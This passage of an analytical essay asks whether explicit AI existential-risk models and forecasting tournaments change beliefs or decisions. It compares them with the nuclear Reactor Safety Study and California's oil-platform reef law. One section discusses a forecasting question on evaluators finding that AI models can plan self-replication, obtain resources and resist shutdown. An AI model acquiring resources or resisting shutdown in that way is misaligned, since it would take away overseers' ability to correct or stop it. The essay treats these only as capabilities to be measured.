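A shared diagram might have helped, for example by letting the concerned group see sooner how much the sceptics' low estimates relied on timing. It might also have failed as the PIBBSS workshop did, where participants spent most of their time discussing what the steps meant.

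Testing a model's effect directly would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to work through the steps and half to read the same argument in prose, then compare everyone's overall estimates before, just after and a few weeks later. The evidence on AI risk models described so far is much weaker. The workshop summary has no before-and-after figures, and a single overall estimate from each of Carlsmith's reviewers can't show whether the premises changed their minds. Carlsmith did change his own estimate, but he is one person and wrote the model.

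A model could also be useful without changing its users' probabilities. Koçak and colleagues distinguish between reconciling the people in a dispute and helping an observer understand it. The 2023 project left its participants nearly as far apart as they began, but it did well on the second standard. It produced a much better description of their disagreement, from which a reader can learn that the two groups agree about powerful AI, disagree about what happens next and trust different people.

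### Whether people change as they predict

Crux scores depend on people knowing how they would react to news, and the 2023 project provided an early, informal test of whether they do. The concerned group often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them lowered their estimates substantially when politicians began paying attention to AI that spring. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that this seems inconsistent. A general change in political mood could matter more than any one law, but in that case the questions missed what would change people's estimates.

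The answers could also change with a little more thought. One question asked what participants would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of existential risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, which is lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The median participant now saw the disasters as reassuring rather than alarming, so a crux score based on the ten-minute answers would have shown the wrong direction of change.

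#### The tournament's forecasts three years later

Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall on the 38 near-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

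The olympiad result is some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. Based on this result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now consider the experts' view 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters' (8.6 / 2.3). But it is only one question, and both groups thought the result very unlikely. A better forecast about mathematics also does not show that the experts are right about extinction, which depends on the goals AI systems have and how people respond.

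The sceptics in the 2023 project had already said that news of this kind would barely change their estimates. One question was whether AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, which is harder than winning an olympiad medal. The median sceptic would have put the risk at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The sceptics thought 2100 was too soon for catastrophe, but most of them already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century. Their doubts were about robots, widespread use and motives, and an olympiad medal is little evidence about any of those.

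The accuracy check scored the forecasts people made in 2022. It did not test whether the same people became more worried when their forecasts about AI turned out to be too low. Testing that would give better evidence about how beliefs change.

#### The question about dangerous capabilities

The METR question is the most useful one to watch because the institute published the expected reactions in advance. It can't resolve as no before the end of 2030. It resolves as yes if there is credible evidence by then that METR, or a group with similar aims, has concluded that leading models have all three abilities.

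- They can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- They can obtain the money, computing power or other resources they need to do so.
- They can resist attempts to shut them down when operating outside a controlled environment.

An evaluator must show that a model has these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. The evaluator decides what counts as effective, and if evaluators disagree, a panel decides. An alarming incident would therefore not be enough by itself, nor would a model with only one or two of the abilities. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong thought one of the requirements was much harder than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to do it.

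If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's estimate should rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the typical pair of opponents should end up further apart. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would be a sign that the danger was closer, some would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time, and some thought these two effects would roughly cancel out.

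Even then, the event people react to may differ from the one they imagined in 2023. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may have pictured a model defying a government that is trying to switch it off, while someone who doesn't may have pictured a model that barely meets each criterion. One sceptic said in advance that he would not be much alarmed, because the three abilities might be weak, a model that has them need not use them, and the finding would probably make people work harder on safety. To check the predicted changes, the institute would have to ask the same 22 people for new estimates and ask what had changed their minds.

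### An evening at Harvard

Some people change their beliefs in response to argument more readily than the sceptics did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the reviewer who had called Carlsmith's 5% much too low, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

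About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The average, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer and six lowered it. The size of the change depended on how much people said they had heard about the subject before.

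| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing before. Two of the ten experts moved down and the other eight stayed in the same range, so the result for experts depends on two people. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so some of those eight may have changed their minds by too little for the survey to detect. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts could make better use of the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's case.

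Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people more familiar with the subject tended to give lower ones. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares took the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern in people who had not had time to think of objections.

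The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The survey at the talk was anonymous, but Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected. There was no comparison group, and people answered the second time right after the event, so the results can't show whether the changes lasted.

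Together, the survey and the 2023 project suggest that familiarity with the arguments doesn't alone determine who changes their mind. The sceptics initially knew the arguments less well than their opponents, read a great deal and still hardly changed their views. They started with estimates near 0.1% and had reasons to distrust such arguments, while the newcomers at Harvard started near 50% and had come to hear more.

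## What risk models changed in older fields

Unlike the participants in those projects, American nuclear regulators and California's legislators had decisions to make, and each group had an explicit model to consult. The regulators had a 1975 study of reactor accidents, and the legislators had a 2010 comparison of ways to dispose of old oil platforms. The platform model does not estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites it as proof that a model can end a long dispute.

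### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated the worst damage that a large reactor accident could do. It gave no probability because experts did not think anyone could calculate one. In 1972 it began the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, directed the three-year, $3 million project.

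No commercial reactor had had a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had to build up its probability from those of smaller failures, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one fault and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree, the kind of diagram Barrett and Baum later used for AI, works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers had some records of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, and the team used fault trees to turn those rates into probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

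As an example with invented figures, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If a fault tree shows that emergency cooling fails one time in 100, this sequence melts the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. If the containment building fails in a tenth of those cases, radioactive material escapes once in a million reactor-years. The team added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in a melted core, then modelled how radioactive material would spread and how many people it would harm.

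The total was one case of severe core damage every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, or one every 100 to 1,000 years for a country with 100 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors in January 1975, published the study that October. In a press release that its chairman later quoted to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

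### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the Executive Summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others were new to the debate.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study handled common-cause failures badly, where a single event such as a fire disables several parts at once.

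An invented example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose an accident happens if two pumps both fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a fire that disables both, the probability rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

Other errors had the opposite effect and raised the risk estimate. The study did not account for operators improvising during an emergency, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Lewis and his colleagues saw no way to weigh the errors in the two directions against each other.

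Operating experience could not settle the matter either. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If melts happened once in 100 reactor-years, the chance of this would be about 5%, so the record was fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower. But the study's estimate was 100 to 1,000 times lower than one melt per 100 reactor-years, and the record was too short to confirm it.

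The reviewers also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly. They said its Executive Summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest, described the contents poorly and understated the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same could happen with AI.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and announced that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the review with every future copy of the study. The staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or to judge which accident sequences mattered most, if they took the criticisms into account.

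The Electric Power Research Institute, the nuclear industry's research body, thought the reviewers had been too harsh. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it argued that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had probably overstated it.

### Three Mile Island and the ranking of accidents

Two months after the NRC's announcement, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which WASH-1400 had listed among the main contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

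The NRC could have acted on this earlier. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither its research nor its regulation gave enough attention to small leaks and human error, although the study had found them important. They also praised the study for establishing the "topology" of many accident sequences, meaning how one failure leads to another. Experts had endorsed the ranking, but it had little effect until an accident bore it out.

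WASH-1400 regained its reputation because of its account of how accidents happen, but the same accident made its estimate of how often severe damage occurs harder to believe. Suppose American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then. If severe damage happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one case would have been about 5%, and if it happened once in 100,000, about 0.5%. A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it suggests that the study's range was too low.

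After the accident, official commissions recommended using risk assessment more. In 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, called the method important for licensing reviews, for new reactor designs and for deciding what to research and inspect. The NRC's historian thought it did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

The ranking still depended on probabilities, though. Relative probabilities are more robust than a total because an error that affects every sequence equally leaves the order unchanged. But many errors affect some sequences more than others. In the pump example, suppose that a single valve could also cause the accident and fails 0.05% of the time. If the calculation leaves out the fire, the valve looks five times as dangerous as the pumps. When the fire is included, the pumps are about twice as dangerous as the valve, so a safety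 budget based on the first calculation would go to the wrong part.

### The argument over bottom-line numbers

Opponents of nuclear power and other hazardous industries continued to attack the numbers. George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who also advised the NRC on reactor safety, wrote a well-known reply, *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, which *Risk Analysis* published in 2004. In the working-paper version, Apostolakis (2003) answered the charge that analysts care only about the final figure. He wrote that none of the many analysts he knew worked that way. They looked for the dominant accident scenarios and the uncertainties, and the lower a reported probability was, the more suspicious of it they became.

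He insisted that regulation should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Traditional safety rules require backups and margins without anyone calculating how likely a failure is. Risk-informed regulation largely keeps those rules and adds the risk assessment as another source of information. For example, a plant that wants to test a valve less often can show that the valve adds almost nothing to the risk, but the regulator will also ask whether the backups remain adequate. Touzet and colleagues recommended a similar combination for AI.

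The change was slow. Apostolakis described three phases in an industry's adoption of risk assessment. Safety engineers are sceptical at first, then use the method to find dangers they had missed, and finally trust it enough to relax rules that add cost but little safety. The American nuclear industry entered the first phase in 1975. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely, but kept it subordinate to traditional protections. It did not issue guidance on using risk estimates to change a plant's requirements until 1998.

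His best evidence that probabilities can show which dangers to address first, when a list alone would not, comes from the space shuttle's power units. Engineers using a qualitative method had identified 313 ways the units could fail and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A later quantitative assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the critical list.

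The shuttle also shows how wrong a model's overall probability can be. Critics pointed to old studies that put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as once in 100,000 flights. By 2003 NASA had lost two in 113 flights. Apostolakis replied that another early assessment had given a range from one loss in 230 flights to one in 76. The pessimistic end of that range implies about 1.5 losses on average in 113 flights, which is much closer to the actual record. He doubted that the old studies had gone through the rigorous peer review he considered essential. That is a reasonable defence of good assessments, but a minister who has only the number can't tell from it whether the assessment was a good one.

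Apostolakis's reply also leaves out who publicises the results. Experienced analysts may care little about the total, but the NRC made it the main message of its 1975 press release. Apostolakis himself valued one total. According to him, experts before WASH-1400 thought severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study put the frequency much higher than they expected and showed that many such accidents would do limited harm. This changed how nuclear engineers thought about safety, even though the frequency estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

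### The dispute over oil platforms

California has 27 offshore oil and gas platforms, and their leases require the owners to remove them completely when production ends. The largest, Harmony, is taller than the Empire State Building. Rockfish and other sea life have settled on the underwater frames, and some people wanted to leave the lower parts in place as artificial reefs. Others wanted the oil companies to remove everything, as they had promised. Memories of a large oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969 made the dispute more bitter.

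According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a model ended decades of stalemate. Twenty of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which the legislature enacted almost unanimously as AB 2503.

Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015) describe the model, called PLATFORM, in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*. The California Ocean Science Trust commissioned it for a state agency as part of a wider study. The team first ruled out wind farms, fish farms, gas terminals and a hotel as impractical, which left removing the platforms completely or cutting them off 85 feet below the surface.

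The model then scored both options on eight attributes, such as cost, air pollution, fish production and "strict compliance" with the leases. Users weighted each attribute by how much the difference between its worst and best outcomes mattered to them. An option's overall score was the weighted sum of its scores.

This simplified version uses invented figures:

| Attribute | Weight | Complete removal | Partial removal |
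|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sea life | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict compliance | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 40 | 80 |

Partial removal scores 80 and complete removal scores 40. Someone who cares as much about strict compliance as about cost would raise the weight on compliance to 100, and complete removal would then win by 100 to 80.

The real model behaved similarly. For Harmony, strict compliance was the only attribute whose weight could reverse the recommendation by itself. The model recommended partial removal for every platform when that weight was zero and complete removal for every platform when it was 100. Uncertainty about the cost mattered much less. The team had estimated it from 40 earlier projects, in which actual costs averaged 12% more than planned.

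In the terms used for AI, the team had found a crux, and they needed a model with numbers to find it. But the crux was partly a result of their modeling choices. They used strict compliance with the leases to stand for several worries that were hard to measure, including long-term pollution and damage to the natural ecosystem. Some of these are questions of fact. Hecht (2010), a UCLA legal scholar writing when the law was new, reported that its opponents doubted the environmental benefits and worried about leaving such huge structures in the sea. The model would have represented those doubts as a strong preference for complying with the leases.

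#### Who tells the story

Much of the evidence for the model's success comes from people with a stake in the software. PLATFORM runs in Analytica, the program also used for the 2023 AI model. The magazine article *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015) identifies its author as the chief executive of Lumina Decision Systems, which makes Analytica. Swamy also worked at Lumina. The 2023 article also recommends Analytica.

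The figure of 20 out of 22 organisations doesn't appear in either of Henrion's 2015 accounts. The journal paper reports a "near consensus", which the team inferred from discussions with those involved, but gives no count. The only active dissenters it reports were local environmental groups, who argued that excusing companies from the cost of full removal would encourage more drilling. Henrion's magazine article also describes the legislature as voting "almost unanimously".

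The Ocean Science Trust is a little more independent, although it commissioned the study. It says that the study informed AB 2503 and that the bill changed to reflect some of the findings on sea life and cost. If so, the model helped to improve an existing bill, which is a smaller achievement than the 2023 article suggests. The paper by Henrion and colleagues also claims less than the article, saying only that the results "played a role".

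Money may have mattered as much as the model. Partial removal of all the platforms would save about $500 million, and under the proposal at least 55% of that would go to a fund for ocean conservation. The near consensus came after the team added this split. Environmental groups and oil companies could both gain from the plan, whatever weights they would have entered in the model.

#### What happened under the law

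Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed AB 2503 in September 2010. It lets the state consider, case by case, leaving part of a platform in place. In February 2015 Henrion expected work on the first platforms to start within a year.

Ten years later, no company had turned a California platform into a reef under the law. Smith and Byrd (2025), in *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation*, listed all 27 platforms as still standing. Production had ended for good at nine of the 23 in federal waters, but their operators had not submitted a final application to decommission any of them. Nor had any operator shown serious interest in the reef option. Smith and Byrd, who work for the offshore consultancy TSB Offshore, gave three main reasons:

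- Operators feared that they would remain liable for the reefs.
- They thought the division of the savings was unfair. By Smith and Byrd's account, 85% would go to conservation.
- The first company to apply would have to pay to set up the state's reef programme.

The Gulf of Mexico, by contrast, has more than 600 platforms that states have taken over as reefs. The California study examined liability and concluded that the state could manage it. But none of the model's eight attributes measured whether a company would want to apply, so near agreement on the best outcome showed little about whether it would happen.

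Later decisions also went against the plan. In December 2023, the federal Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement chose complete removal as its preferred approach for the 23 federal platforms. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that strongly favours reefs, the bureau acknowledged in its decision that partial removal was better for the environment. The decision doesn't rule out reefs, because each platform will still get its own review. A bill to substantially rewrite the 2010 law passed the state senate 30 to 4 in 2018, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *SB 588* (2018), but Smith and Byrd were still asking for changes seven years later. The platform they expected to go first, Holly, is in state waters, and officials were still preparing its environmental review in 2026, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Offshore Decommissioning*.

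The model therefore seems to have clarified a dispute and helped shape a law, but nobody has yet used that law to carry out the recommendation based on the model.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Reactor analysts had records of how often real parts failed, and could test more parts if they had too few records. Nobody has comparable records for most steps in an AI risk model, such as the chance that a trillion dollars of damage leads to the permanent loss of human power. Lewis and his colleagues accepted that expert judgement could be used in place of data. Their example was racecourse betting odds, which match the results well because the people who set them have seen a great many races, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover.

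When the data were inadequate, they advised using the trees to work out how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify". This advice supports the people who want AI risk models mainly as maps. But engineers can draw a reactor's trees from its design plans, whereas the steps in an AI risk model come from an argument about systems that don't exist yet. Workshop participants working through Carlsmith's steps could not agree on what some of the steps meant.

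Even reactor risk models had trouble with software. Apostolakis praised his colleagues for refusing to use models that treated software as a black box to assign failure rates to digital control systems. They tried to understand how the software might fail and relied on testing and backup systems for protection. Today's AI systems are much harder to understand than that software.

Three Mile Island also gave the reactor analysts a test that AI modellers may not get. The accident was serious enough to show which parts of the study were right, and the industry survived to learn from it. Smaller AI accidents could test the early steps of a model in the same way, but the final steps describe a disaster that may leave nobody to correct the estimates.

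The platform dispute also differs because much of it was about values, which people could express as weights. They had two practical options to compare and cost data from earlier projects. The possible policies on AI are open-ended. To compare a pause in AI development with mandatory testing, a user of a model like PLATFORM would first have to enter the probability of catastrophe under each, which is what the concerned participants and the sceptics disagree about.

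## Whether the models changed decisions about AI

American nuclear regulators and California's legislators left records that show how models affected their decisions. Decisions about AI are newer and many are private, so most of the evidence on whether models affected them comes from one large funder and the people who produce the estimates.

The best evidence that a model changed a decision would be a published decision that cites the model or its estimate among its reasons, although officials sometimes cite a study to support a choice they have already made. A decision-maker's statement that an estimate influenced them is weaker evidence, because people often misremember why they changed their minds. If somebody commissioned a model, or the modeller hoped it would inform decisions, that shows how the model was meant to be used but not whether it affected a decision.

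### A request for better tests

The clearest public case involves the 2022 forecasting tournament, which had no diagram or list of premises. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to propose better AI benchmarks. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* (2026) that the tournament partly inspired this request.

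The tournament's forecasters had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament had also shown that progress on those benchmarks was not a crux for people who disagreed about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, the public write-up of the request cites the tournament, and the institute heard that the tournament's results had played a role.

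Both findings matter to a funder choosing which tests to pay for. If worried people and sceptics both expect AI to pass a test, the result will favour neither side, so the money is better spent on a test they disagree about.

This decision cites an estimate, but we know how much the estimate mattered only from the institute that produced it. The decision gives only limited support to explicit risk models. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of benchmark scores, and neither tournament finding that Rosenberg mentions depends on anyone's probability of extinction.

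### Carlsmith's report and Open Philanthropy's grants

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations project. Karnofsky and Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy together at the time, described the team's task in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* as working out what risks advanced AI might pose "and what that means for today's priorities". The report was therefore connected from the start to people who made grants. But Carlsmith wrote in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it gave his own "rough, unstable" views and not the institution's. Open Philanthropy paid for the analysis but did not adopt his 5% estimate.

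Karnofsky and Berger listed the report among the year's publications. They also listed major AI grants from 2021, including one to Redwood Research for alignment work and one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing. They did not connect any of these grants to the report.

They gave more detail about housing, making clear which estimate mattered and what decision it might change. Open Philanthropy had reviewed its grants for reforming American land-use rules and updated its estimate of the value of one extra home where housing is scarce. The results persuaded its staff that the grants had done well and that there was room to spend more. It commissioned an outside check of the analysis and was considering hiring someone to run a larger programme, depending on the result.

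The review's silence about AI seems to be only weak evidence that Carlsmith's estimate influenced no grants. Suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that the estimate influenced at least one. If Open Philanthropy had a 90% chance of mentioning such an influence, its silence should lower that confidence to about 9%. If the chance was only 20%, the reader should still be about 44% confident. The 20% figure seems closer to the truth, because the review covers more than $400 million of grants and gives Carlsmith's report a single line.

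Open Philanthropy kept testing Carlsmith's argument, and he added more outside reviews to the published collection in 2022 and 2023, including a set from superforecasters. This suggests that people there still wanted to know whether the argument was right, but it doesn't show that any grants depended on the answer.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In its AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six essays that could change its mind on either of two questions. The first was how likely it is that somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, where AGI means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

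The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health team and some from the team concerned with the long-term future. They disagreed before they had read anything, with answers ranging from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

Open Philanthropy based two-thirds of an essay's mark on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about AGI or its dangers, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts behind those beliefs. An essay could also count as informative if it identified a crux that made clear what to research next, even if no judge's probability changed. The marking scheme therefore rewarded both of the things that supporters of risk models say the models offer.

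The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, announced that Bates's essay had won a $25,000 third prize. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another essay won a second prize for comparing an AI takeover with broad classes of past events, the approach that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

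The largest award, $75,000, went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of the 2022 tournament, which was not a contest entry. Schukraft, of Open Philanthropy, called the account "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

Most of the winning essays were sceptical about the danger, so one reader guessed that Open Philanthropy was now less worried and asked by how much. Schukraft replied that its employees held varied opinions, and cautioned against assuming that even the judges had moved "a ton". He said the winners were sceptical because the contest had asked for challenges. Another reader then asked whether any essay had changed a judge's estimate or identified a crux, and how. Neither the announcement nor Schukraft's reply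 gives an example.

Of the public evidence, the contest comes closest to testing whether arguments about AI risk change a funder's estimates. The effect on the judges appears to have been small, even though the conditions favoured a larger one. The judges were paid to read the essays carefully, and the winners were the essays, out of 135, that had informed them most. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' estimates after the contest, so outsiders have only one employee's summary of his colleagues' views. Judges may also have changed their estimates in opposite directions, leaving the group about where it began.

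The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and one reader, who had expected to learn from the judging, complained that Open Philanthropy had not said which arguments the judges found convincing and which they merely found well expressed. The reader expected most of the writers' and judges' effort to be wasted as a result. An explicit model could have helped, because a judge could have marked which premise's probability they had revised after reading an essay, and by how much.

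#### Estimates that move without moving money

A change in a judge's estimate might not have changed any grants. For example, the minister's $10 billion programme has a threshold of 0.1%. The lowest answers on the panel were 10% for AGI by 2043 and 5% for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI is at least as likely by 2070 as by 2043, so a judge who held both views would put the risk at 0.5% or more. If that judge replaced the 5% with Bates's 1.6%, the risk would still be at least 0.16%, and the programme would still be worth funding.

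A funder choosing between causes faces a higher threshold. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety does three times as much good as a dollar spent on the best alternative when the risk is 20%, and the benefit is proportional to the risk. The money should then go elsewhere only if the funder's estimate falls below about 6.7%. If the estimate falls from 20% to 10%, AI safety is still one and a half times as good, so the grants stay the same, and nobody could tell from a list of them whether the funder had used the estimate or ignored it.

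### MTAIR after 2022

In 2021 the MTAIR team hoped to inform people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, especially those who choose which AI research to fund. The overview diagram has a box labelled "Investment" at the top for this choice. The modules below it show how the research might affect the catastrophes at the bottom.

The fullest account of what happened next is *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated case study by Lumina, the maker of Analytica. Lumina says the project's second phase is under way, in which Aryeh Englander is working with Lumina's Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion to quantify some of the forecasts and risks, and the effects of possible interventions. Chrisman and Englander also helped build the 2023 interactive model.

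Lumina's case study does not mention any grant or policy that the model affected. Lumina would have had a commercial reason to mention one, since it advertises the software with stories about how clients have used it. But Lumina wrote the case study while the work was still going on, so the omission is not evidence about any later effects.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, was one of the decision-makers the MTAIR team hoped to reach. It helped fund the project, but it decided to do so before there was a finished model to consult. The PIBBSS fellows, who spent their workshop correcting the steps, were researchers with no grants to award. MTAIR's public record contains a plan to inform decisions and a working tool, but no decision-maker in it reports having used the tool.

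### AI companies and governments

AI companies publish policies that set out what safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. According to Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute has informed decisions about these policies, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. He wrote that companies and governments are concerned with tracking how AI affects biological and cyber risks, and that the European Union's AI Code of Practice also covers this. He added that the institute has worked with "the relevant actors" and that he believes this affected important decisions, but he could not say which decisions or how because of confidentiality.

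These claims come from Rosenberg, who runs the organisation that supplied the forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than a statement by a company or an official, who would know what else had affected the decision. An adviser sees that a client asked for an estimate and later acted, but may not learn whether the client would have done the same without it. Rosenberg's other examples are weaker still. His institute has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and to American and British bodies that work on AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites its research. These examples show only that people who advise governments have seen the estimates.

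He also said that national security officials were interested in ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. The results suggested that AI would match the best human forecasters in roughly a year if trends continued. The officials may want to use AI to make forecasts rather than act on forecasts about AI.

One reader argued that influencing company policies was no great achievement, because the policies were poor or companies ignored them in pursuit of profit. The reader added that superforecasters had put the risk of extinction so low in the tournament that their advice might even have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly covered biological weapons and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree.

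His reply answers the worry about extinction forecasts, but it also narrows the claim. The institute's work for companies has mostly concerned more familiar harms, like the cyber attacks SaferAI modelled, and none of it shows that a company has acted on an estimated probability of losing control of AI. The reader's more general point also holds, because evidence that an estimate influenced a policy doesn't show that it improved the policy.

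#### Forecasts of what a safeguard would do

Rosenberg said that the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers are often conditional ones about policy, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyber attacks. A company can learn from an overall probability that it has a problem, but to choose between safeguards it needs an estimate of the risk under each.

Such estimates are easy to get wrong in the way the rain and sprinkler example illustrates. Suppose a company adds a safeguard only to models that its tests show to be dangerous. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of leading to a serious attack without the safeguard and a 6% chance with it, while a harmless model has a 1% chance. An accurate forecast of an attack would then be 6% if the company adds the safeguard and 1% if it doesn't. The safeguard appears to multiply the risk by six because only dangerous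 models get it, although it cuts their risk by two-fifths.

Rosenberg thinks prediction markets have no good way to collect causal forecasts, and his institute asks experts directly. The forecaster has to imagine the same AI model with and without the safeguard. The MTAIR diagram could not have provided that comparison, because its arrows represented only evidence, not causation.

The certification scheme that Touzet and colleagues proposed could leave much better records of the models' influence than private advice does, because anyone with access to the estimates and limits could see when an estimate had determined whether a system went on sale.

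### The argument over paying for forecasts

In the spring of 2026, a successful forecaster cited the lack of public results as a reason to stop funding forecasting. He had once spent about a year at the top of the rankings on Manifold, a prediction market that runs largely on play money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimated that funders connected to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He wrote that for other causes they could point to hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

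He also argued that forecasting's supporters start with a tool and look for problems to solve with it, as he thought cryptocurrency enthusiasts do. If forecasts were really valuable, he would expect funders to spend most of the money on teams answering important questions, but much of it went to building platforms. His explanation was cultural. He thought forecasting was an enjoyable game for people who like being right, and that it let them feel productive while they played.

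Coefficient Giving had already announced in February 2026, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, and Coefficient Giving said it would still make important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for advanced AI. A reader of the essay put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

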